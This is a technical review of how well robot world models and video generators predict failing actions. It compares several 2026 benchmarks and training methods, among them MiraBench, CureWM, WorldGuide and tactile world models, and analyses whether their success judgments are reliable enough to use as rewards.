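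Researchers test separately whether a video obeys physics, whether it follows the action, and whether it shows the action failing when it should. Only the last test directly measures feasibility, but most benchmarks cover the other two.

### Videos that break physical laws

In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 video models the same 300 tasks, each a first frame and an instruction. A judge model scored each video 0 or 1 on each of six physical criteria and on whether it followed the instruction. The best model, Kling 3.0, averaged 6.60 out of 7.

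All 13 models scored lowest on the two criteria closest to feasibility. A video fails the contact criterion if, for example, an object rises while the gripper holds nothing. It fails the support and motion criterion if an object hovers or falls at the wrong speed. Kling 3.0 passed each criterion in about 85% of videos. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 passed them in 58% and 57%, although it followed the instruction in 89%.

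These scores depend on a judge that is often wrong. Chu and colleagues trained it on most of their 12,000 human ratings and tested it on 1,400 others, using a balanced mix of videos with and without violations. It agreed with people 74% of the time overall, but only 70% on contact and 66% on support and motion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse on both, at 60% and 61%. The judge's scores for the two criteria also never differed by more than 0.01 for any model. It may be failing to distinguish them, but the scores could also be close because some failures violate both, such as a kettle that floats along behind a gripper.

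In *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the researchers take measurements from a video before asking a model to judge it. Two annotators labelled 761 generated videos for five kinds of violation, and the researchers built a detector for each kind. The contact detector tracks points on the object to find out when it moves, then selects up to 12 frames in which the gripper and the object come closest. A VLM examines close-ups of these frames, and each frame receives the score

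s = 100(P_C + ½P_U)

where P_C is the VLM's probability that the gripper is touching the object and P_U its probability that the picture is unclear. The detector keeps the highest score from any frame that the object's movement follows within 36 frames. It then combines this with a second VLM's opinion of the whole video. A low contact score suggests that the object moved before anything touched it.

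The five detectors had an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon when it was given 16 evenly spaced frames. The gain was largest for objects passing through solid surfaces, where the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.89. The detector for this case used the same Gemini model and basic prompt, and used geometry only to choose which frames the model received. Gemini's lower score was therefore partly due to being given frames from the wrong moments.

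Human labelers found that objects moved without plausible contact in 20% of the videos from Cosmos 3 Nano and about 80% of those from Wan2.2 5B, a general video generator. The detectors wrongly flagged 8 to 18% of real recordings.

Even a perfect contact detector would not flag the video of the full kettle rising, because the fingers touched the kettle before it moved and the video doesn't show how hard they pressed. Such tests can identify impossible videos, but a video can be possible and still show the wrong result for a particular action.

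In *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models on RBench, a broader test with 650 pairs of images and instructions. The score combines physical plausibility, task completion and visual quality. Wan 2.6 came first with 0.607 out of 1. It scored higher on four-legged robots (0.723) than on handling objects (0.546), which is consistent with the weakness in contact that Chu and colleagues found. Sora v2 Pro came 17th with 0.362, though OpenAI's review system blocked about 50 of its videos.

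For ten of the models, Deng and colleagues compared the ranking with the preferences of 30 people and found a rank correlation of 0.96. A benchmark can rank models this well and still score individual videos poorly, because its errors partly cancel out over hundreds of videos. When Yang, Ni and colleagues applied RBench's physical score to individual videos, using Qwen models as judges, the average AUROC was only 0.62. A robot's reward has to score each attempt separately, so the AUROC is the more relevant figure.

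### Whether a robot could do what the video shows

WorldPhy and RBench both give a model credit for following instructions when its video reaches the state that the instruction describes. If the instruction is to lift a kettle, a model that always showed the kettle rising would get full marks on this part, even when the grip should fail. A high score for following instructions therefore doesn't show that a model can predict failure.

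*RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test by extracting the movements from a generated video and having a robot perform them in a simulated copy of the scene. For videos of robot arms, a network infers the joint movements by comparing successive frames. For videos of human hands, software reconstructs the hand's pose and converts it into gripper positions. The researchers checked both methods on real recordings of successful attempts. The simulated robot repeated the success about 97% of the time for hands and 96% for robot arms, so most failures with generated videos should come from the videos rather than from these methods.

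Wan 2.6 again did best among the general models. Its videos of human hands led to success in 83% of attempts to pick up an object and 80% of attempts to put one in a drawer. With videos of robot arms, the figures were 20% and 0%. Training another model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, on 50 real recordings per task raised its success rate at picking up objects with a robot arm from 10% to 50%, and at the drawer task from 0% to 20%.

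In one of Wan 2.6's failures, the fingers touch an object without grasping it, and the object rises with them. Yet the same set of videos scored near-perfectly on PAI-Bench, a benchmark of how plausible videos look.

A video like this is an optimistic prediction because it shows success for a movement that fails. But the success rates don't measure optimism alone, because they also count videos in which the robot never finishes the task. The benchmark also tests only movements the model chose itself, so a model would get no credit for correctly showing a policy's bad grasp failing.

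### Altering a successful action so that it fails

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, test predictions of failure directly. They start with recordings of successful tasks, such as putting an apple in a crate, and keep the first frame. They then alter the commands in one of six ways:

| Alteration | Change to the commands | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halves the hand commands from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
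| Early release | Cuts the hand commands to 2% between 40% and 80% | The object falls in mid-air |
| Carrying slip | Runs the hand ahead of the arm by a quarter of the recording | The hand opens too soon |
| Shaking | Adds three cycles of shaking to both arms between 25% and 70% | No stable grasp forms |
| Tilted wrist | Turns both wrists by 0.8 radians (46°) between 15% and 85% | The grasp is misaligned |
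| Overshoot | Makes the left arm's commands 30% larger between 10% and 75% | The hand misses the object |

Every task receives the weak grip, the early release and one of the other four. The researchers define optimism bias as

OB = E[Y(v̂⁻) | Y(v*⁻) = 0]

Here v̂⁻ is the video the model generates for the altered action, and v*⁻ is what would really happen. Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. E is the average over scenes, tasks and alterations, and the condition after the bar restricts it to actions that really fail. Optimism bias (OB) ranges from 0, when the model never shows these actions succeeding, to 1, when it always does. The benchmark reports 1 − OB as a percentage called failure preservation.

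Some of the 12 model configurations receive the robot's joint commands as numbers, and the others receive a written description of the action.

| Model | Input | Tasks completed with the normal action (%) | Failure preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo 2B, trained further on GR-1 data | Commands | 92 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18 | 12.8 |
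| DreamDojo 14B, trained further on GR-1 data | Commands | 92 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 70 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100 | 35.9 |

Further training on recordings of GR-1, a humanoid robot, raised the 2B DreamDojo model's task completion from 14% to 92% but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. The 14B model improved almost as much on normal actions, but its failure preservation stayed at 12.8%, below the 2B model's both before and after the training.

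### An expectation of success that outweighs the action

Yang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the training data cause this bias. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model can predict most of them well from the first frame alone. The researchers write the model's prediction as a product of two factors:

p(v̂ | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v̂ | o) × p_residual(v̂ | o, a)

The first factor is how likely a video *v̂* is given only the scene *o*, and the second adjusts for the action *a*. Suppose 99 of every 100 lifts in the training data succeed, so the scene alone gives odds of 99 to 1 that the kettle rises. A model that has seen very few weak grips may have learned only that a weak grip multiplies the odds of a slip by 20. The odds of a rise then fall to 99 to 20, and the kettle still rises in 83% of the generated videos. In reality, the kettle doesn't rise if the grip is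 below the required force, however often other lifts succeed.

This explanation fits the change in the smaller DreamDojo model, which learned from more successes and then showed fewer failures. But the experiment didn't vary the share of failures in the training data, so it can't isolate their effect. The explanation fits the larger model less well, because that model's failure preservation was already very low before the GR-1 training, when it completed only 18% of normal tasks.

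The number of tests is also small. All but one of the 12 failure-preservation scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests 39 tests per model. If so, the smaller DreamDojo model went from 19 preserved failures to 9. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of two or three tests between other models could be.

### What the failure score measures

The formula depends on whether a video shows success, but the automatic judge instead compares late frames from two generated videos, one for the normal action and one for the altered action. It labels a frame "same" if the object is in roughly the same place or state in both videos. If most of seven frames get that label, the test counts as a case of optimism bias.

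Comparing the videos generated from normal and bad commands works as a test of optimism if the normal video shows success. If it shows failure, two matching failures also count as optimism. Before its GR-1 training, the larger DreamDojo model completed only 18% of tasks with normal actions, yet the benchmark gives it an optimism bias of 87%. The model probably generated similar videos for both sets of commands, many of them showing no success, since it is unlikely to have shown success much more often when the commands were bad. Its score is therefore better evidence that it is insensitive to changes in the action than that it is biased toward showing success. After the GR-1 training, the model completed 92% of normal tasks, so the same score is much stronger evidence of optimism.

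Poor video can cause the opposite error. If an object changes shape or disappears in the altered video, the judge may answer "different", and the model gets credit for predicting failure. Wan 2.1 had the best failure preservation, at 87.2%, but it completed only 58% of tasks with the normal action and kept the object's appearance consistent in about half of the frame comparisons. Yang, Shen and colleagues warn against treating its low bias as a sign of reliability.

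The judge, an open VLM named InternVL3-78B, agreed with human annotators on 88% of 294 clear cases, but its accuracy varied by model. For Happy Horse, it caught only a third of the cases that people marked as biased, so that model's 56.4% probably makes it look better than it is.

The models that receive text also have an easier task in one respect, because the text describes what goes wrong. One prompt describes a robot that picks up an apple but "releases its grip prematurely". A model can show the apple falling because the sentence implies it, without predicting what would happen when the hand opens. When the researchers gave Cosmos-GR1 14B the action in words instead of commands, its failure preservation rose from 15.4% to 30.8%.

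Some of the prompts are poor translations of the commands. The weak-grip prompt for the apple specifies 0.1 N, while the command only halves the hand's movement. Lifting a 150 g apple with two fingers takes nearly 2 N per finger at a friction coefficient of 0.4, so the prompt describes a grip far too weak to lift it. The tilted-wrist prompt instead implies success, because it describes the robot moving the unstably held apple "to place it into the bottom shelf" of the crate. A model that showed the apple arriving there would be following the prompt, but the benchmark would count this as optimism.

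MiraBench also assumes that every alteration causes failure. For *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu and colleagues executed action sequences with the same six kinds of alteration at various strengths. On one set of simulated tasks, 484 altered sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. Many of these alterations may have been milder than MiraBench's, so MiraBench's altered sequences could succeed much less often. But nobody can know which predictions of success were correct without executing MiraBench's actions.

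A model that rarely predicts success for failing sequences may still be unable to tell them from successful ones. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues found that Cosmos Policy predicted success for only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also predicted failure for 99.7% of successful ones.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

The most direct check is to give a model the commands from a real attempt and compare its video with the recording. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 335 recordings of two kinds of robot and of human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each recording contains several attempts, and about 40% of the attempts failed in the recordings that people performed or steered. A vision-language model describes the real result of each attempt, for example that the gripper is holding a green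 cup, and these descriptions are the criteria for judging the predicted video.

In tests of seven models, some generated videos reproduced the arm's motion accurately but got the result wrong. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, while the generated one picks it up. Such errors can occur even when the model has received the exact commands.

*DreamTrue* (2026) provides figures from a simulator. Four VLAs supplied 240 sequences of commands for three two-armed tasks, a world model generated a video for each, and people judged whether the videos showed success. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, the best-fitting line for the baseline world model was

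predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

A policy that always failed would therefore appear to succeed about 9% of the time, and one that always succeeded would appear to succeed about 100% of the time. If the model made errors at the same rate in every combination, its optimism bias would be about 9%. MiraBench reports optimism biases of 51% to 87% for the models that receive commands.

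The two benchmarks used different world models and tasks, so this gap has several possible explanations. People judged whether each video in the simulator test showed success, while MiraBench's judge counted any two matching outcomes as bias. The simulator test's failures also came from policies attempting the tasks rather than from deliberately altered commands, and the baseline model may have modeled such movements better. Its predicted success rates were still off by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Its false successes were most noticeable for weak policies, whose failed grasps it showed as completed tasks. A robot trained on this model's predictions would start with a weak policy, so it would encounter these errors from the outset.

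## Which data teach a model to tell working actions from failing ones

Robot datasets contain mostly successes, and adding some failures may not be enough to stop world models from being too optimistic. Cosmos Policy, which predicts a value for each action, had 300 failed attempts among the 2,000 in its official training data for the LIBERO benchmark. Xu and colleagues tested the released model on 484 action sequences that had failed when executed, and it predicted success for 79% of them. Its average value for these sequences was 0.601, compared with 0.603 for working sequences from the same starting situations.

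### One action per situation

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why failures may not be enough. In their argument, a model takes a situation *x* and an action *a* and returns a score f(*x*, *a*). Its predicted probability of success is σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Its loss is −log σ(f) when the attempt succeeds and −log(1 − σ(f)) when it fails.

Suppose the data contain only one action for each situation, so that knowing the situation is enough to know the action, *a* = π(*x*). From any predictor f, one can then build another that never receives the action:

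h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The first proposition is that h returns the same score as f for every recorded attempt, and so has the same loss. Training on such data therefore does not favour a predictor that uses the action over one that ignores it.

Suppose a robot grips every dry 1 kg kettle with 25 N per finger and every wet one with 15 N. The dry kettles rise and the wet ones slip, so half of the attempts fail. A model could fit these data perfectly by learning that wet kettles slip. It would then wrongly predict that a 25 N grip on a wet kettle would fail.

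### A working action and a failing one from the same start

The second proposition covers data in which the same situation appears twice, once with an action that works and once with one that fails. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same score *u*, so its loss on the pair is

log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) + log(1 + eᵘ)

This sum is smallest at *u* = 0, where the model predicts 50% for both actions and the loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. At *u* = 2, for instance, the loss is 2.25.

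A predictor that uses the action can give the working action a higher score. If the two scores differ by Δ, the loss is lowest when they lie at equal distances above and below zero, which gives

2 log(1 + e^(−Δ/2))

With a gap of 4, the model assigns an 88% probability of success to the working action and 12% to the failing one, and the loss falls to about 0.25. A wider gap brings the loss closer to zero.

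The pairs have to be common enough to affect the average loss noticeably. If *n* examples include *m* pairs, a model that ignores the action has an average loss at least (2*m*/*n*) log 2 higher than the contribution from the best possible loss on the other examples. With 50 pairs among 1,000 examples, that is only 0.07.

These results are about what the data can distinguish, and they don't show that real networks ignore actions. A network that has seen weak grips fail on saucepans may predict that they will fail on kettles too, even if it has seen only one grip per kettle. Policies with some randomness may also try several actions in similar situations. Xu and colleagues used a simplified loss for the proofs, and the second proposition doesn't guarantee that training will find the predictor that separates the actions.

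### Making failures out of successes

Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, produces approximate versions of these pairs. It alters the commands in successful demonstrations in the six ways that MiraBench uses, at several strengths, and leaves everything before the alteration unchanged. The researchers execute each altered sequence to see whether it works, then further train an already released model on both the failures and the successes. They keep the model's design and its original loss. For Cosmos Policy, they set the target value of a failed sequence to zero.

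Researchers have to execute the altered sequences because they can't tell from the strength of an alteration alone whether the action will fail. On LIBERO, weakening the grip with an alteration strength of 0.4 caused no failures in 56 test runs, while a strength of 0.6 caused 40. Successful runs just below such a threshold are useful too because they show how far an action can change and still work.

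The training set added 242 failures and 580 successes to the official data, all from the LIBERO-Goal tasks. The table compares the resulting model with a baseline trained for just as long on the official data alone.

| LIBERO task set | Failing sequences predicted to succeed | AUROC | Working sequences predicted to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
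| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On the Goal tasks, the baseline ranked working and failing sequences no better than chance, while CureWM ranked them correctly about three times in four. Its ability to rank them transferred somewhat to the Spatial and Object tasks, but hardly at all to LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer. The Goal figures come from the best of four training runs. Across those runs, the model predicted success for 30% to 43% of the failing sequences. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations missing from the official training data, so the test provides little evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar demonstrations.

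A model could achieve some of this improvement by recognising a kind of alteration that usually makes actions fail, such as an early release, without judging the particular case. To check for this, Xu and colleagues compared sequences only with others that had the same kind and strength of alteration. The average AUROC across 21 such groups still rose from 0.537 to 0.714.

But the improvement was uneven. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but stayed at about 0.5 for shaking arms. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the model also marked more working sequences as failures, 68% compared with 35% before.

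Leaving one kind of alteration out of the training data also gave mixed results. In one test group, two models that had never trained on actions altered to weaken the grip wrongly predicted success for 24% and 40% of those failures, compared with 60% for the released model. When tilted wrists were left out instead, the share of tilted-wrist failures wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 58% to 70%. So training a model on some kinds of mistake doesn't guarantee that it will recognise others.

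### Why a less optimistic model may be no better

Suppose a model gives every action a value of 0.6, and any value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success. The model is wrong about every failing action. If further training lowers all its values to 0.3, it will be right about every failing action but wrong about every working one. Its AUROC is 0.5 both before and after the training, because it gives working and failing actions the same value.

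Xu and colleagues produced something close to this by labelling all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had worked. The resulting model predicted success for 10% of the failures in its training data, compared with 17% for CureWM, but it also gave the working sequences in those data an average value of only 0.147. On new sequences, its average gap between working and failing actions was 0.103, while CureWM's was 0.282.

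The same distinction matters for the most direct test of which failures to collect. Developers could run a policy and keep its failures instead of altering demonstrations. To compare the two methods, Xu and colleagues ran the released policy 8,000 times and obtained 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. Both models received the same successes, number of failures per task and amount of training.

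| Added failures | Average value, working sequences | Average value, failing sequences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 |
| Policy's own failures | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 |
| Altered demonstrations | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered the values of working and failing sequences by similar amounts, so they mostly made the model more pessimistic overall. The altered demonstrations mainly lowered the value of failing sequences, as we would expect if comparing sequences that begin from the same state teaches a model to use the action.

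This comparison favours the altered demonstrations, though, because the test failures came from the same six kinds of alteration. A test on the failures of a new policy might give a different result. The altered demonstrations and the policy's own failures also differed in when and how the attempts failed, and nearly 62% of the policy failures came from two tasks. Xu and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the shared start alone explains the difference, or that a policy's own failures are useless in general.

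It is also uncertain how much the successful altered sequences contribute. In the main runs, the gap was 0.282 with them and 0.152 without them. But across repeated runs, models trained without them predicted success for at least 43.4% of the failures, and models trained with them did so for at most 43.0%, so the two ranges are only 0.4 percentage points apart.

### The same method on a physical robot

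Xu and colleagues then applied CureWM to Ctrl-World, a video world model, using a Franka robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They trained the model on 90 failures, 24 successful altered sequences and 31 unaltered successes. They trained the baseline on only the 31 unaltered successes. They scored each prediction by whether its final image was closer to a photograph of the real success or of the real failure.

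In two evaluations with 30 failing sequences, the number of predictions that looked more like success fell from 27 to 10. AUROC, measured by distance from the successful photograph, rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Three people also judged the videos for the first 15 failures without knowing which model had made each one. A majority saw success in eight videos from the model before this training and in none from CureWM. The automatic measure counted 13 and 6, so it overstated how often both models predicted success, but it also showed a decrease.

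The hardware test is easier than the simulated one in one way, because a model could do well by recognising the kind of alteration without learning how strong a grip has to be. Weak grips, early releases and slips while carrying failed every time at the strengths the researchers used, and only tilted wrists ever worked. The experiment also didn't give the two models equal amounts of training data. Even with the 24 successful altered sequences added to its training data, the baseline predicted success for all 15 failures in the first evaluation. This suggests that training on failures made the difference, but the baseline still had 55 distinct recordings to CureWM's 145.

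Training on the cup did not help with picking up a cube, but training directly on cubes moved the predictions for failing actions slightly further from success.

### Learning from a failure without copying it

Training on failures is a problem for models such as Cosmos Policy, which both choose actions and predict their results. The original loss trains the model to reproduce recorded commands, so a recording of a bad grip also teaches it to grip badly.

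On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, Xu and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy on altered grasping attempts. After 5,000 training steps, the policy opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30. After 20,000 steps, it had mostly recovered, to 26 and 29. When they switched off the imitation part of the loss for failed attempts, the 5,000-step policy opened the drawer 20 times and closed the double door 30 times. Copying bad actions seems to explain part of the decline. The policy may also have partly forgotten the drawer and door tasks, because the grasping data contained no altered attempts at them.

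Adding such attempts produced the best failure detector, with an AUROC of 0.839 compared with 0.634 for the released model, and the policy opened the drawer 25 times. But when Xu and colleagues had the model generate several actions and execute the one with the highest predicted value, they found no statistically established improvement in control.

Peng, Liang and colleagues designed their world-action model, *FACT* (2026), to learn from failures without copying them. The model first produces an action, then uses it to predict the future video and a measure of task progress. Training excludes failed attempts from the imitation loss but includes them in the video and progress losses, with the video of the failure and a lowered progress value as the targets. A recording of a weak grip thus teaches the model what weak grips lead to without making it more likely to use one.

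This order also avoids the weakness of DreamZero, whose predicted video depends on the instruction rather than on a given action. Peng and colleagues report that adding failures improved performance and reduced false predictions of success, both in simulation and on real two-armed robots. The progress value can also rank several proposed actions. But the failures come from the policy itself, and in Xu and colleagues' comparison such failures did little to help models tell working actions from failing ones. FACT changes the model and the loss as well as the data, so the two results don't contradict each other.

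### Pairing attempts that look alike

CureWM requires someone to restore the starting situation and then execute an altered action, which is easy in a simulator but slow on hardware. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for pairs among existing attempts.

They first train a world model on successes and failures together. Some of the failures come from disturbing a simulator, and others from running half-trained policies, whose mistakes often look almost like successes. A vision-language model then marks the moment each failure begins. For a segment of a successful attempt, the method searches for failures of the same task that begin at about the same point, and picks the one that looks most similar. Further training pushes the model's predictions for the two apart with the loss

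L = max(0, 0.7 − d)

where d is the distance between the predicted futures, weighted towards the moments and features that matter most. Once the distance reaches 0.7, the pair no longer affects training.

A simple classifier using the model's predictions distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.81 before the pairing stage and 0.87 after it. For short segments near the moment of failure, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.85. For those early in the attempt, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, perhaps because failures and successes differ less at that point.

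Liu and colleagues also used the distance to train a policy, rewarding actions whose predicted results were close to a successful demonstration. The table gives success rates on 12 two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin simulator, in clean scenes and in scenes with random variation.

| World model used in training the policy | Clean scenes | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Trained on successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% |
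| Trained on successes and failures | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| Same, with random success–failure pairs | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| Same, with matched pairs | 85.7% | 86.1% |

Adding failures raised success by about one percentage point, and matching them to successes raised it by more than two further points. Pairing each success with a random failure of the same task was worse than using no world model. Liu and colleagues explain that random pairs also differ in layout and in how far the task has progressed, so the model learns to distinguish them by those differences. This agrees with the first proposition, that a model can rely on the scene instead of the action.

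The choice of reward also mattered. Two simpler rewards, based on similarity to the goal and on prediction error, had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.50 even when Liu and colleagues computed them from the model trained on failures. The weighted distance reached 0.85. A model can therefore contain information about failure that a poorly chosen reward doesn't use.

On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts (18.3%), compared with 7 of 60 (11.7%) for π0.5. Chance could easily produce this difference.

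### Actions that nobody executes

*DreamTrue* trains a world model on new actions without having a robot execute them. It changes where the robot's hand ends up in a recorded attempt, computes the commands that would take it there, and has the world model generate a video from those commands. Because no recording shows what would really have happened, a second model scores the video for visible defects, such as an object rising after the gripper has missed it. This second model was trained on people's labels for 44,900 generated videos. Reinforcement learning then makes the world model more likely to generate high-scoring videos.

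In 160 tests with altered actions, people found a defective interaction in 6% of videos, down from 48%. Another world model, GE-Sim 2.0, had a rate of 7.5% without this method, so other approaches can achieve similar results. When policies ran inside DreamTrue, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline, and the tendency to overestimate weak policies almost disappeared.

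The method can correct only errors that are visible in the video. Its developers acknowledge that where the view is limited, it may reward a video that looks right but is physically wrong. Training may therefore stop the model from generating videos in which objects float, but not the one in which a 15 N grip lifts the full kettle.

A model can also predict the success rate accurately but be wrong about individual attempts. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares generated attempts with reference ones and reports that models that closely matched the reference success rates could still be wrong about which failures occurred and when. These models also tended to understate how much a change in the scene affects success. A robot that learns from such a model might therefore receive a low reward for an attempt that would have worked or a high reward for one that would have failed.

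### Choosing what to record next

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that a world model makes false predictions mainly for combinations of situation and action that are rare in its training data. To test this, they trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks, including walking, arcade games and handling objects.

One of the errors they describe is a prediction that hardly depends on the action. They measure it by swapping the actions between examples and computing

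ratio = prediction error with swapped actions / prediction error with the true actions

A ratio near 1 means that the model makes much the same prediction whatever the robot does, and anything below 1.1 is counted as ignoring the action. The original training sampled video frames evenly, so it drew more from tasks with long recordings. Sampling evenly across tasks raised the average ratio by 0.29 without any new data.

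Hansen and Wang also propose ways to detect unreliable predictions while the model is running. One turns the predicted encoding ẑ into an image and encodes that image again:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

A large difference suggests that the prediction is unlike anything the model has learned to represent. After adjustment for the amount of motion in the scene, this measure and two others each had a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the accuracy of the generated video. However, they may miss the error that matters most for feasibility. If a model has learned from thousands of successes that kettles rise, a video that wrongly shows a kettle rising will resemble what it has learned.

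The researchers then collected 50 attempts at each of ten new tasks in several ways. To compare how useful the data were, they used the model to plan actions and scored the results from 0 to 1. Random behaviour scored 0.118.

| Source of the new data | Action-swap ratio | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| A robot that does nothing | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
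| Actions with the least reliable predictions | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| An expert policy | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| People playing freely | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Training on random actions made the model about as sensitive to the action as training on expert data did, but planning was worse than with no new data. One likely reason is that random movements seldom reach the steps that determine whether a task succeeds, such as closing a gripper around an object. Planning scores were as high with expert data as with free play, but planning needs only one good action at a time, so this doesn't show that expert data taught the model to recognise bad ones. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, and the model is small and was not trained on data from real robots.

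Coverage of many situations and contrast between actions in the same situation are different requirements. A dataset with one lift in each of a million kitchens could still fall under the first proposition. CureWM's data contain several actions for each situation but cover few situations. *OnlineWM* (2026) tries to provide both. It searches a simulator for examples where the model gets the effect of the action wrong, rather than ones where it merely predicts poorly because the scene is complicated, and then trains the model on alternative actions in those situations.

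### What touch and force can add

When a robot grips the 1 kg kettle and the 1.8 kg kettle with 15 N per finger, the starting images and commands are the same, but only the lighter kettle is lifted successfully. Even a predictor that fully uses the action therefore has a total log loss of at least 2 log 2 on such a pair. Matching these attempts by appearance would make things worse, because the model could tell them apart only by an irrelevant difference, such as a shadow.

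With a force sensor, the inputs for the two kettles differ before the fingers slip, but only after the robot has started to pull. Before contact, the sensor reads zero for both. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, two fingers each pressing with 15 N can support 12 N. As the arm pulls upward, the load on the fingers grows equally for both kettles until it reaches 9.8 N, when the lighter one leaves the counter and the load levels off. The heavier one stays on the counter while the load climbs to 12 N, and then the fingers slip.

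*Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) tests how much touch improves prediction. Cameras inside the robot's fingertips film how a soft surface deforms. The world model receives these images, ordinary video and the commands sent to the robot, and predicts what the robot will see and feel next. Given identical video frames of a hand around a cup, it can predict that the cup will rise if the fingertips register contact and stay on the table if they don't.

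The model with touch predicted paths for moving objects that were about 33% closer to the real ones than a vision-only version's, on average over five tasks. It was also 29% better at following the laws of motion, for example by leaving a cloth still when the hand hovers above it. When the researchers used each model to plan a real robot's actions, touch made little difference to reaching for things but raised success by up to 35% in tasks that depend on contact. The goals were ordinary images, so touch helped only by improving the predictions. The prediction tests used commands from recorded demonstrations, so they don't show how well the model would tell a working grip from a failing one.

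Predicting slip comes closer to that. *FeelWorld* (2026) reports 98.6% accuracy at predicting contact and 99.7% at predicting slip. The slip figure overstates the model's skill if slips are rare, since a model that never predicted one would also be right most of the time. The model caught between 81% and 86% of real slips, and its slip predictions were correct between 81% and 86% of the time. Adding touch to a planner that had used only vision raised its scores by 5 to 12.5 points.

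*HiTac-WAM* (2026) goes further by predicting contact, fingertip deformation and the risk of slipping for each proposed action before the robot carries it out. These predictions depend on one another, since a fingertip can't deform without contact. The predicted slip risk is close to the feasibility judgment the kettle requires, if the robot has already touched the kettle or has other evidence of its weight. In *FAWAM*, He, Yan and colleagues (2026) similarly object that most robot models treat force as one more input and make little use of it to predict how an interaction will develop.

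Developers can't get force readings from ordinary internet video, so they have to collect them with robots or gloves fitted with sensors. These sensors differ so much that recordings from one may not suit another. A reward model that scores finished attempts can use the recordings to detect when the load stopped rising or the fingers slipped.

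## Whether the judgments are reliable enough to serve as rewards

A reward is reliable enough if training with it raises the true success rate. Whether it does depends on how often the judge is wrong, which attempts it gets wrong, and whether training makes those attempts more common.

### When errors average out

Suppose a judge watches each finished attempt and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successes it approves, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it approves. Suppose also that its chance of error depends only on whether the attempt really succeeded. A policy that succeeds with probability *p* then earns, on average,

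E[reward] = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

The average reward rises with *p* whenever TPR is larger than FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time receives an average reward of 0.235, and one that succeeds half the time receives 0.55. Training for higher reward therefore also pushes the policy toward a higher success rate, even though the judge approves a fifth of failures.

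The errors do slow learning. If one policy succeeds 5% of the time and another 10%, a perfect judge gives them average rewards that differ by 0.05. With this judge the difference is only 0.035 and the false approvals add noise, so telling the two policies apart takes between five and six times as many attempts as with a perfect judge.

### How many approvals are correct

False approvals matter more if developers train the policy to imitate the approved attempts. The table shows what happens when 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed. Its last row uses the error rates that CureWM, the world model trained on altered demonstrations, had on the LIBERO-Goal tasks.

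| TPR / FPR | Successes approved | Failures approved | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20% | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| 90% / 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 62% / 30% (CureWM) | 31 | 287 | 10% |

When successes are rare, reducing false approvals helps far more than catching the last few successes. Raising the TPR in the first row to 100% would increase the share of approvals that are correct to only 21%. CureWM's rates depend on counting any predicted value above 0.5 as a success, a threshold that its developers used only to diagnose errors. A stricter threshold would reduce both false and correct approvals.

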